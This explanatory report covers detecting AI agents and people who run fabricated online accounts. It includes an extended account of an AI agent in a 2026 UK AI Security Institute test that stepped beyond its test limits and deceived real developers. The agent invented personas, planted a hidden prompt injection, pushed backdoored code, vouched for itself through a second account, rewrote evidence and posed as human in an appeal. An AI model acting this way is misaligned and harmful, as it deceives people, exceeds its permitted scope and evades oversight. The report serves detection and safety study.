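# Detecting AI agents that pose as real people through fabricated accounts

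## What fabricated accounts are and what changes when an AI agent runs them

A fabricated account is an online account whose stated identity is false. Its operator may have invented a person or impersonated a real one by copying their name and history. People have long used such accounts to win arguments in comment sections, post fake reviews, defraud strangers and make a government's position look like public opinion. Software built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this work. It can keep up a persona (the name, history and manner that the account presents) and talk to people through it for days. Most methods for detecting fabricated accounts, and most of the vocabulary for describing them, date from when humans ran the accounts.

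### Sockpuppets, troll farms, bots and agents

A sockpuppet is an extra account that its operator presents as a different, independent person. Some researchers use the word more loosely. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) counted any account whose owner had at least one other, and found 3,656 of them in nine discussion communities. Some owners made no effort to hide the connection. The paper calls accounts that posed as separate people "pretenders", and only these fit the narrower definition.

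A troll farm is an organisation that pays people to run many fabricated accounts. The best-known example is the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that existed from 2013 to 2023. American prosecutors charged it in February 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* sets out their allegations that the agency had hundreds of employees, a budget of millions of dollars a year, and departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation and finance. Prosecutors said that more than 80 of its staff were working on the United States in July 2016. These staff allegedly routed their traffic through American servers, opened hundreds of social media accounts under stolen or fictitious American identities, and posed as activists. After the election, they allegedly staged one rally for the president-elect and another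 against him in New York on the same day. Prosecutors did not allege that any of this changed the result. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media* (2019) also names the agency as the leader of Russia's social media effort around the election.

A social bot is a social media account that software operates, wholly or partly. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) complained that reporting on "Russian bots" lumped automated accounts together with accounts that employees ran by hand. They proposed keeping "social bot" for the automated ones and "sockpuppet" for the manual ones. Some accounts fall in between, and nobody has settled how much scheduling software a person can use before the account counts as a bot. *Social Bots* (2017) avoids this problem by counting partly human-steered accounts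 as social bots too. AI agents make the proposed split unworkable because a program can now run the kind of account that people used to run by hand.

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means using accounts together while misleading others about who runs them. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, reserves the term for sophisticated networks in which false identities are central and the operators work to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Meta has dropped that condition, so a network that deceives a few people for money could now qualify.

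An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a code repository. Definitions vary. The definition in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) covers any language-model system that plans and acts towards goals over multiple iterations. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, requires a system to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, includes two further properties that are important for deception, namely that the agent keeps its state from one interaction to the next and that it can act without a person approving each step.

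### Four questions about an account

Public discussion of "bots" tends to conflate whether an account is automated, whether its identity is false, whether it secretly acts with others, and whether it does harm. The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. After reviewing 103 papers on bot accounts, Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, distinguished whether a bot imitates a human from whether its owner means harm. For example, a bot that posts weather reports is useful and many spam bots are harmful, but all of them are obviously bots.

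| Account | Automated? | False identity? | Secret coordination? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather bot that declares itself | Yes | No | No | No |
| Troll-farm employee posing as a local activist | No | Yes | Yes | Intended |
| Honest user who has a chatbot polish her posts | Only the wording | No | No | No |
| TomWikiAssist, an agent that edited Wikipedia | Yes | No | No | Minor rule-breaking |
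| MJ Rathbun, an agent that attacked a programmer | Yes | Not clearly | No | Yes |
| Agent with an invented persona, sent to defraud someone | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that volunteers recognised its writing as AI-generated and flagged it, and that the account soon replied that it was an AI agent. According to Gizmodo, the account was blocked after it was found to be running unapproved bot scripts. Its offence was automation without permission, and it did not try to maintain a human identity when challenged.

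The AI agent MJ Rathbun was hardly better disguised but did more damage. In February 2026 it submitted a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) to Matplotlib, a charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers who decide which changes enter the project, closed the request, and the agent responded by publishing a blog post that attacked him. Willison (2026) thought the pull request "clearly AI generated" and noted that the account's profile had a suspicious run of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which are associated with the agent software OpenClaw. People also pose as AI agents. 404 Media saw a huge amount of this on Moltbook, a social media site meant for AI agents.

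Scammers can use AI for the same purposes as the honest user in the table. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting scams, in which an operator builds trust by text message over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. All 34 insiders they interviewed about AI, from late 2024 into 2025, said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish drafts, translate and compose replies. A test for AI-written text cannot distinguish these workers from someone who wants help with her English, and it will miss a human troll who writes without AI.

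A fabricated account is defined by its false identity, which is often the hardest of the four properties to observe. Many detection methods therefore measure automation or coordination and infer from it that the identity is false. This inference can flag genuine accounts and miss fabricated ones.

### What an agent changes

Running a convincing persona used to require a person. Gressel and colleagues found that in one division of a scam company in Myanmar, with about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust, nearly all of it through scripted text conversation. An AI agent could plausibly take over that work. But insiders said that trafficked labour still cost less than paid access to the models, and none reported a scam run from start to finish without people. The savings are clearer for an operator who would otherwise have to pay wages or who has no staff.

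Memory is a second change. Human operators use playbooks and notes to keep a persona's story consistent, and colleagues have to read those notes before taking over a conversation. In the agent that Gressel and colleagues built for an experiment, software did this work. Each morning it built a new prompt from the persona's backstory, an agenda for the day, a summary of each earlier day's chat and the last 20 messages, then added new messages as they arrived. Other components restarted the conversation after long silences and made the replies resemble casual texting.

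Twenty-two volunteers exchanged text messages with a human and an AI agent over seven days, without knowing that one of them was an AI. Both partners followed the same broad plan for winning trust, and the agent could draw on everything a volunteer had told it when replying. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the human with 18%, or about ten people and four people. The volunteers also gave the agent higher trust scores (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages.

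This is weak evidence that agents outdo professional scammers. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and the human and agent partners recommended different apps under different pretexts. It is better evidence that an agent can sustain a false identity for a week with people who have agreed to talk to it and expect a human, which matters more for detection. Some volunteers had moments of doubt, usually because their partner seemed to know too much about too many things.

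The last change is that nobody has to order the deception, as somebody does at a troll farm. An agent that needs no approval for each step may deceive as a way to finish some other task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an agent invented identities to pressure a maintainer, although nobody had told it to deceive. The Decoder reports a similar claim from MJ Rathbun's operator, who says he neither commissioned the post attacking Shambaugh nor read it before publication. If his anonymous account is true, an investigator looking for a sponsor with a motive would have found a man who set up an experiment and left it running.

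Detectors will still mostly meet operations that people help run. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, see no clear evidence that fully autonomous groups of agents are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply local knowledge and judgement while models provide volume, translation and help maintaining personas. Mixed accounts are hard to detect. Gorwa and Guilbeault noted in 2018 that any human involvement was enough to cause errors in the best academic bot detectors of the day.

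### Mass campaigns and targeted deception

The Internet Research Agency mostly ran a mass campaign, in which many accounts address a large public to shift opinion or make a view look popular. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the agency's content in 2016, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Mass campaigns leave a lot of data behind, and investigators usually find them by looking for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent.

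Targeted deception needs only one or a few accounts, aimed at a particular person who has something the operator wants, such as savings, a password or the authority to approve a change to a program. This is social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring someone into doing something harmful. With so few accounts, investigators may have almost nothing to compare. Kumar and colleagues, for example, identified two accounts as sockpuppets if both had posted from the same IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) in the same discussion within 15 minutes, and had done so in at least three discussions. Most of the groups they found contained just two accounts, so the method can detect small groups. But it would miss two accounts that appear together only once, to press one person for one decision, and it would miss a single account that sends private messages.

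Real operations combine the two. Prosecutors said the agency kept a list of more than 100 real Americans whom its employees had contacted through false personas, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported. The list included notes on each person's political views and what the employees had asked them to do. Romance-baiting scammers send mass messages to strangers, then focus on the few who respond well. They encourage those few to move to an encrypted app, away from the safeguards of the platform where they met.

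### Who can see what

The platform that hosts an account has access to the most evidence. It can compare all its accounts at once, and it holds IP addresses, sign-in emails and browser fingerprints (combinations of settings that help a website recognise a device), which outside researchers normally don't get. But it cannot see who or what is using the account. Careful operators can disguise an IP address, and the platform can no longer see a conversation once it moves to another service.

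The person contacted sees one conversation in detail. She knows what the account is asking of her and can check its story against what she knows, or ask for a call. She has no login records, so she cannot tell whether three strangers who all urge the same thing have the same owner. A video call also proves less than it once did. Scam operations described in interviews by Gressel and colleagues routinely used face-swapping software for brief "verification" calls.

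An AI developer, the company that makes the model, may be able to read the operator's instructions. If the agent runs through the developer's own service, the developer can have much of the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did. An instruction to pose as a human would appear there. Without such an instruction, the transcript may look innocent because it consists mainly of weeks of friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues tried popular safety filters on romance-baiting dialogues, and the filters flagged none. A developer cannot see what happens when someone runs a downloadable model on their own hardware.

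Evaluators test how models behave, often before release. Because an evaluator sets the task and can read the whole transcript, it is better placed than anyone else to establish that an agent deceived people without being told to. But it only knows what happened in its own tests, and a model that recognises a test may act differently outside it.

### How to describe a detector's performance

Recall is the share of the accounts sought that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that were flagged correctly. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all accounts examined that are of the kind sought. When that kind is rare, innocent accounts far outnumber it, so mistakes make up a larger share of the flags. Improving one figure often worsens another. Kumar and colleagues chose strict criteria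 to favor precision, and observed that looser ones might raise recall but also produce more false positives.

Calculating recall requires knowing which accounts are fabricated. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe this as the "ground truth" problem. Researchers train bot detectors on accounts that people have labelled by hand, and people are not especially good at recognising bots. Agents with invented personas make the problem worse, because the most successful personas are never labelled as fabricated. Unless the researchers planted the accounts as part of an experiment, a recall of 90% means only that the detector found 90% of the fabricated accounts that people had already identified.

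## Two attacks on software projects, one run by people and one by an AI agent

Outsiders can rarely see everything a fabricated account did. Two attacks on open-source software are exceptions because much of the deception took place on public pages, and evaluators also had the agent's transcript from the second attack. Anyone can read open-source code and propose changes to it. If a maintainer approves a malicious change, everyone who installs the next version receives it. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack. Both attackers needed a single maintainer's trust, and both seem to have used extra accounts to get it.

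### The xz Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of the Linux operating system include. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. In spring 2022, strangers using names such as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress, and Kumar called for a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By 2023, Jia Tan was publishing new versions of the software.

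Two of those versions, from February and March 2024, contained a backdoor, hidden code that would have let its owner run commands on other people's machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing unrelated software when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the problem to XZ Utils and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

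The evidence had been public for about two years before Freund's disclosure. Jia Tan's patches carried dates and time zones. The complaints were in a public archive, and the complainers' names and email addresses appeared almost nowhere else online. After the disclosure, people reviewed these records and noticed, for instance, that a few of Jia Tan's changes carried an Eastern European time zone, although most carried China's. They had little reason to look earlier, because many honest contributors use pseudonyms and many honest users complain about slow maintainers. The public evidence still does not prove who Jia Tan was, or that the same operator ran the apparent supporters. People almost certainly did the work, since the campaign began before language models could have sustained it.

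An AI agent can get through the early part of such a campaign much faster. Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, describes an agent that used the name Kai Gritun on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Within two weeks of creating its account, the agent had opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories, and maintainers of some major projects had accepted several. It then wrote to maintainers to offer paid consulting, citing the accepted work as its credentials. Its GitHub account did not disclose that it was an AI. The agent earned trust in a similar way to Jia Tan, but its purpose appears to have been commercial.

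### The test at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model for cybersecurity work, and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the models' full abilities, staff gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

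AISI later counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These figures are not a basis for ranking the two models, because AISI says that most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that nothing establishes that the models faced the same conditions. Only Mythos 5 invented people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent registered accounts with six internet-address and tunnelling providers to put attack tools online.

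### From a keyword search to a false name

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent was supposed to attack only the simulated network, but it searched the public internet for words connected with the network's fictional theme and found a real repository whose name matched. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain happened to match an entry in network records the agent had seen during the test. Neither developer had any connection with AISI. Gooding explains in *UK Cyber Test* that the agent set out to get malicious code into the next release of the developer's software because it expected a machine inside the simulation to download and run that release automatically, though no such machine existed.

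The target was myNetwork, a network-scanning program. The agent read both developers' GitHub histories, collected their email addresses and confirmed that one address was live. It also used the record of past changes to estimate when the developer it was targeting would be online. The developers could see almost none of this, because GitHub doesn't show users who has read their profiles. GitHub could have seen some of the requests, but ordinary visitors and recruiters make similar ones, and only AISI's transcript showed that these were part of a plan.

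The agent had more trouble getting an account. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's later study of the run, reproduces an edited version of the working notes that the agent carried forward. According to the notes, GitHub instantly suspended the agent's first two accounts, but the third survived. GitHub's registration checks had therefore caught the agent twice before it contacted anyone. The agent only had to try again, because nothing tied the third account to the two that GitHub had already suspended.

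The agent's first public move was a bug report containing a prompt injection, a hidden instruction intended for someone's AI assistant to obey. The instruction was invisible to people reading the page but present in the underlying text, which a coding assistant could fetch. The agent's notes listed a pull request as the fallback if nobody responded, and the agent later opened one. The pull request contained a real bug fix and hidden malicious code.

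### The second account

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, was using GitHub to build his portfolio after more than 20 internship rejections. He found the malicious code and posted a warning on the project's page. Reuters (2026) reconstructed what followed from archived GitHub messages and emails sent at the time.

The account that had opened the pull request, miraholt31, insisted that the change was harmless. Then a second account, lbrandt-dev, joined the discussion as Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany. "Brandt" claimed to use myNetwork and to have reviewed the code without finding malware. The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification".

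On the page, this looked like two people agreeing, but the transcript showed that one agent was behind both accounts. According to a summary of its reasoning in the main diagram of AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) describes in detail, the agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". GitHub had both accounts' registration and login records, which other readers lacked. Even so, a cautious automatic rule could easily have missed the pair. Kumar and colleagues' rule, for instance, counted only pairs that had appeared together in at least three discussions, while Miraholt31 and lbrandt-dev needed only one to put pressure on the maintainer.

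When challenged, the agent also edited earlier posts and rewrote the history of its proposed code, removing the version that Demir had objected to. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent claimed the malicious part was left over from private testing. While claiming to have fixed the mistake, it added a new malicious version, and it went through three versions in all. Such changes leave traces because GitHub marks edited comments and shows when someone has replaced the history of a pull request, and people who follow a discussion may already have the original wording in their email.

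The agent meanwhile approached both developers outside GitHub under other false names. It sent five file transfers. Gooding reports that two carried malicious files and that the other three urged the maintainer to accept the change and release it. AISI could not determine whether the recipients opened any of them. Neither GitHub nor Demir could see these messages. Apart from AISI, only the maintainer could have noticed that strangers were pressing for the same decision both in public and by private message.

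Besides posing as a person, the Mythos 5 agent left a message in the style of an automated bot. It wrote that the pull request had approval and only needed to be merged, and it intended the message for the next AI agent to come along.

### Invented people or copied ones

The agent appears to have invented these people rather than impersonated real ones. The passages that Willison quotes from AISI's technical report describe "fabricated personas" and a second account "masquerading as another human user", but do not mention a particular person whom the agent copied. Reuters, Gooding and SC Media do not identify a real Lena Brandt either. The word "fabricated" alone does not rule out a borrowed name or photograph.

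When an account impersonates a real engineer, she can discover it and object, or a suspicious maintainer can write to her at an address he finds himself. Neither is possible when the engineer is invented. The maintainer then has only the weaker clue that the engineer has no history, which is also true of many newcomers.

### Accounts that other agents picked up

AISI ran its agents separately and did not intend them to communicate. In another run, a Mythos 5 agent left the credentials for its GitHub account in a public place, where agents in other runs found them and took over the account. Gooding writes that the credentials were exposed because the agent had embedded them so that its attack tool could communicate through GitHub, while iTnews reports that the agent leaked them deliberately for other agents to use. AISI also found public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for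 reusing accounts. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, one agent wrote rules for the others on how to avoid using up their shared allowance of requests to GitHub.

Investigators usually try to work out which accounts have the same operator, but here they would also have had to find out how many operators were using each account. The agents were all trying to solve the same set of challenges, but no person had organised them into a group, and they were connected largely by notes on public pages.

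GitHub eventually suspended the shared account, and a Mythos 5 agent then appealed, posing as a human. The Wikipedia agent TomWikiAssist, by contrast, had soon admitted to being an AI. A platform therefore cannot count on an agent to identify itself when challenged.

### What stopped it

Demir stopped the attack by examining the code. He ran it inside an isolated container, a sealed-off environment for software that might be dangerous. The agent was briefly able to run commands in the container, but it did not escape or obtain any credentials. Demir told Reuters that the replies from the two accounts "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He then asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his analysis, and it supported his conclusion. The maintainer agreed with him and rejected the pull request "for security reasons".

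Demir did not realise that he was dealing with an AI. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters. He had found malware and inferred from it that the person defending it was dishonest. Freund also started from the software's behaviour and only later had reason to doubt Jia Tan. Neither man needed a method for recognising fabricated accounts, because they could test the code regardless of who had written it. When a false friend asks someone for money or an introduction, that person may have nothing comparable to test.

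AISI found out another way, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. The data was going through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff checked the agent's activity, found the malicious pull request and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 212,840 messages from the runs, using automated scans and expert reading. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

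Unusual network traffic triggered the alert, which would not have gone off if the agent had deceived the same people over an ordinary connection. AISI had the most revealing evidence, including a summary of the agent's plan to make its two accounts look independent, but it had no system for checking transcripts during the runs. Part of the transcript could have served as a warning. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's chain of thought, and The Record reports that at one point this model apparently refused to help with social engineering and account compromise instead of producing a summary.

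### How far the incident can be generalised

AISI said it had never before seen deception of this severity aimed at a real person, unprompted, in the real world. It also asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". The test conditions were unusual because the models had internet access with their cyber classifiers off, a combination not available to the public. AISI observed only a few events and could not say how likely they would be elsewhere. It knew of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing and found no resulting harm. The incident shows that an agent can do these things without being told to deceive, but it cannot be used to estimate how many GitHub accounts belong to such agents.

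AISI may have encouraged the behaviour by mistakenly giving agents on the newer, harder range the prompt written for the older one. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, that prompt ruled out the intended way into the network, so the agent had reason to think that no permitted solution existed. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. The mistake is at most part of the explanation, because agents in some other runs also overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told any of the agents to avoid social engineering or stay off the open internet, because it assumed that models with alignment training would not need telling. It has since tightened its network controls and begun adding live monitoring.

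The hardest question is whether the agent believed the people it lied to were real. AISI described the evidence as mixed. At one point the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it seems to have kept treating the developers as characters in the exercise, and its notes called them "personas". The later study by Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often supported the view that they were characters with bad evidence, such as the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which is common among real developers. The agent mistook a real person for a fabricated account partly because the person's work showed signs of automation, a mistake human investigators can also make.

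GitHub and the maintainer would have seen the same accounts and messages whether or not the agent believed its targets were real people. The agent's beliefs matter more to someone reading its chain of thought, because a monitor that searches for an intention to deceive real people may find only an agent that describes its targets as part of a game.

### The trace that each step left

The table covers both attacks. "Afterwards" means after Freund's disclosure in the xz case, and during AISI's review of the runs in the other.

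| Step | Trace | Who could have seen it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **xz Utils:** Jia Tan earns trust with useful patches | Dated changes with time zones; little history elsewhere | Anyone | Analysts, afterwards |
| Apparent supporters press the maintainer | Archived emails from people with almost no other online presence | Anyone reading the mailing list | Analysts, afterwards |
| Jia Tan publishes the backdoor | Altered release files; slow logins | Anyone examining or running the software | Freund |
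| **AISI incident:** agent researches the developers | Web requests; searches and plans in the transcript | GitHub in part; AISI | AISI, afterwards |
| Agent creates accounts | Registration records | GitHub; AISI | GitHub suspended the first two; the third survived |
| Agent posts a bug report with a hidden instruction | The report's underlying text | Anyone who inspected that text | Demir |
| Agent opens the malicious pull request | The code | Anyone who read it | Demir, then the maintainer |
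| Second account vouches for the first | Comments close together; login records; the plan in the agent's reasoning | The public saw the comments; GitHub held the login records; AISI held the reasoning | AISI, afterwards; Demir read the comments but took the authors for people |
| Agent edits posts and rewrites the code's history | Edit marks; copies in email notifications | Participants in the discussion; GitHub; AISI | AISI, afterwards |
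| Agent contacts developers under other names | Emails and file transfers | Recipients; the services that carried the messages; AISI | AISI, afterwards; it is unknown whether the recipients opened the transfers |
| Agents share an account between runs | Public credentials and instructions | Anyone who found the pages; GitHub; AISI | Other agents during the test; AISI, afterwards |
| Agent appeals a suspension as a human | The appeal; the transcript | GitHub; AISI | AISI, afterwards |
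| Agent connects through Tor | Traffic leaving the test machine | AISI's security team | AISI's security team, on 28 July |

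## Deciding what to flag and reading a detector's accuracy

Demir and AISI's security team both caught an AI agent posing as a person without looking for one. Anyone building a detector for such agents has to decide whether it should flag automation, false identity, secret coordination or harmful conduct. That decision determines what the detector's accuracy figures mean, because the same account can be a correct detection under one definition and a false alarm under another.

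### What to flag

Academic researchers have mostly looked for automation. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, define a bot as any account that is partly or fully automated, because they consider automation more objective than intent. That definition includes a news agency's account that posts headlines automatically. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, looked for automated accounts that pretend to be people in order to manipulate public opinion. Cresci and colleagues complain that Gallwitz and Kreil classed automatic news accounts as human, and so counted correct detections of automation as errors.

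AI has made automation a worse criterion for flagging accounts. As more honest people use chatbots to write their posts or coding agents to open their pull requests, an automation detector will flag more of them, even if it recognises automation as accurately as before. It will still miss a troll-farm employee who types everything himself.

Investigators usually have to infer a false identity from clues that also fit honest newcomers and people who use pseudonyms, so flagging suspected false identities can catch these people too. Even a perfect identity test would miss an agent that did harm under its own name.

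Looking for secret coordination can expose accounts that seem ordinary when viewed individually. But it can also flag real people, because fans and campaigners often post similar things at the same time, and honest people who give similar requests to the same chatbot may now post similar text. This approach also misses accounts that act alone.

Looking for harmful conduct worked for Demir and Freund, but the evidence comes late. A detector of harmful code would have had nothing to flag in Jia Tan's first two years. Such a detector can also flag an honest programmer who introduces a security hole by mistake.

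What to flag depends on how the flag will be used. A maintainer who wants to keep malware out can judge the code, whoever wrote it. A platform that bans accounts for false identities needs evidence about identity, and should treat automation only as a reason to look more closely.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and that deceptive AI agents run 1,000 of them. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate sounds excellent. It flags 950 of the agents, but it also flags 1% of the 999,000 innocent accounts, which is 9,990. Only 950 of its 10,940 flags are correct, so its precision is about 9%. In general:

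precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Raising recall barely improves precision, which would still be about 9% if the detector caught all 1,000 agents. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or one innocent account in roughly 1,050.

Now suppose that a software project uses the same detector on 200 honest new contributors and one attacker.

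| | Platform | Software project |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent accounts | 999,000 | 200 |
| Deceptive accounts | 1,000 | 1 |
| Correct flags, on average | 950 | 0.95 |
| False alarms, on average | 9,990 | 2 |
| Precision | About 9% | About 32% |
| Time to review every flag, at 15 minutes each | About 2,735 hours | About 45 minutes |

Precision is higher in the project because the attacker is a larger share of the accounts, but the smaller workload is a bigger advantage. A maintainer can read everything that three contributors have submitted, and should be reading their code anyway. Reviewing the platform's flagged accounts would take one person well over a year of full-time work, and new accounts would keep arriving in the meantime. The platform is therefore under pressure to act on flags automatically, even though about ten out of eleven are wrong.

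The 32% figure holds only if an attacker is present. If only one such project in a hundred has an attacker, fewer than 1% of the flags across all hundred projects are correct. Human review is still practical because each maintainer has only two or three accounts to check, but almost every flag will be a false alarm.

Many papers report a figure called AUC instead of precision or the false positive rate. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a detector can have a high AUC and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags.

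Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, showed how large the difference can be. They tested Botometer, a tool that scores Twitter accounts for how bot-like they are, on politicians, openly declared bots and some accounts from Botometer's own training data. Its AUC was 0.85. They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, a common estimate for Twitter, and applied a cut-off score from an earlier study of a German election. Precision was 59% and recall was 20%, which implies a false positive rate of about 2.5%. With the same error rates on the million-account platform above, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

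### Where the labels come from

Researchers get their labels for deceptive and innocent accounts from imperfect sources, and those labels often make a detector look better than it is.

Some researchers treat the accounts that a platform has removed as the fabricated ones. A detector can then score well by reproducing the platform's judgement. Any fabricated accounts that the platform missed are labelled as human, so flagging one counts as a mistake.

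Some dataset builders ask people to label accounts by hand. If a fabricated persona fools the annotators, it is labeled human, and a detector that also misses it is scored as correct. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that annotators are more likely to label an account a bot when they disagree with its opinions. Some builders discard accounts their annotators disagree on, which makes the labels more consistent but removes the hardest cases from the test.

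A third source is accounts whose posts reveal that they are bots. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model". ChatGPT often uses this phrase when it refuses a request, and careless operators had let their bots post it. The search found 9,112 accounts using the phrase. In a sample of 100, Yang and Menczer judged that 76% were probably people sharing ChatGPT's output. Some of the rest kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, and by following those links they identified a network of 1,140 accounts, which they named fox8.

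Their benchmark, Fox8-23, combines these accounts with 1,140 human ones from older datasets. The human tweets were posted years before ChatGPT, which keeps AI-written text out of the human half but also excludes people who now use AI honestly. The benchmark therefore cannot be used to measure how often a detector would flag such people. The bots were found because their operators were careless.

Researchers can also create the bots themselves, so they know for certain which accounts are bots, but those accounts are artificial. In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate personas, posts and interactions, then compared them with data from real accounts. The synthetic bots differed from both real bots and humans in their language and networks. A detector trained on such accounts may therefore learn to recognise little besides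 the output of the researchers' software.

### What the Twitter benchmarks measured

Hays and colleagues tested whether near-perfect results on Twitter datasets reflected a real ability to find bots. They trained small decision trees, which classify an account using at most four yes-or-no questions. On seven of the ten benchmarks where they could compare accuracy, the tree came within five percentage points of the best published model.

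In one widely used dataset, asking whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" classified 98% of accounts correctly. The human accounts came from earlier research on natural disasters, so they had tweeted about earthquakes, unlike the spambots. In TwiBot-20, another popular dataset, asking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best model. The dataset's creators had started from well-known users and automatically labelled every verified account as human.

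Bot detectors often do little better than guessing on datasets they weren't trained on, which suggests that bots are not that easy to recognise. Hays and colleagues trained models on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bots and the share of humans correctly identified, so guessing gives 0.5. On six of ten datasets, the result was between 0.52 and 0.57. The three best results, from 0.77 to 0.84, were on datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

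Cresci and colleagues, some of whom had built these datasets and tools, objected that a detector should never use a feature that helped to determine the labels. They said that the tree that relied on verification was unrealistic, and that it was unfair to compare a rule fitted to one dataset with a general-purpose tool. But Hays and colleagues had explicitly said that their trees were meant to expose shortcuts in the data, not to be useful detectors. A more complex model could exploit those shortcuts without anyone noticing.

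The reply is stronger when it points out that Hays and colleagues tested only detectors that learn from labelled examples and judge accounts one at a time. Their results therefore give little evidence about methods that compare groups of accounts. Cresci and colleagues also doubt that better collection could produce a representative dataset, because nobody can take a random sample of bots whose operators are hiding them. That defends the people who built the datasets, but it gives no reason to trust a detector's high score on one.

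### The dispute over Botometer

For years, Botometer was the bot-detection tool social scientists used most. It combined more than 1,000 features of an account into a score, and researchers often chose a cut-off and counted every account above it as a bot. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that this is circular when the aim is to estimate how common bots are, because the best cut-off depends on that same base rate. Researchers can get almost any answer by moving the cut-off.

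In 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on 521,991 followers of German political parties, using the cut-off from the election study. It flagged 51.8% of them, although that study had reported 9.9% in 2017. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once. Others had been inactive for a long time, shared posts from Instagram or let a mobile game tweet their scores.

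They also examined 121 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots. They saw no sign of automation in 116 of them, many of which belonged to doctors, researchers and health organisations. The other five used some automation for harmless purposes, such as listing job openings. Precision in this sample was therefore about 4% for detecting automation and zero for detecting malicious accounts posing as people.

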